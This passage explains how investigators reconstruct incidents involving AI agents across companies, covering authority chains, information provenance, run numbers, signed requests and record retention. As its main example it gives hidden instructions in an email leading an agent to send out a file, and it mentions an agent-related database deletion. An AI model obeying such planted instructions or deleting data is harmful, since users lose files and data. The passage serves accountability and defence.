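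Surapani and colleagues distinguish two histories that an investigator has to connect. The first shows who gave authority to whom, from the user through the company and its agents to the tool. The second shows where the information behind an action came from. If hidden instructions in an email make an agent send out a file, the first history may show a properly authorised agent using a permitted tool. The investigator can trace the action back to the email only through the second history, and the email could be on another company's server.

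A shared run number would help match the records if every company stored it. Digital signatures can also help. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, so a site can confirm that the agent sent them. If the Railway customer who lost a database in April 2026 had used an agent that signed its requests, Railway's records could have shown whether that agent sent the deletion. A signature does not show who asked the agent to act, or why.

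Companies also delete their records at different times. If the shop keeps its log for six months but the agent's supplier deletes its own after 30 days, the complete record lasts only 30 days. Parts of the record can also be lost in other ways. If four companies each have a 90% chance of still holding their part, and the chances are independent, an investigator has only a 66% chance of obtaining all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The shop could reduce this risk through contracts that require its suppliers to store the run number, keep their records for an agreed period and release them to an auditor.
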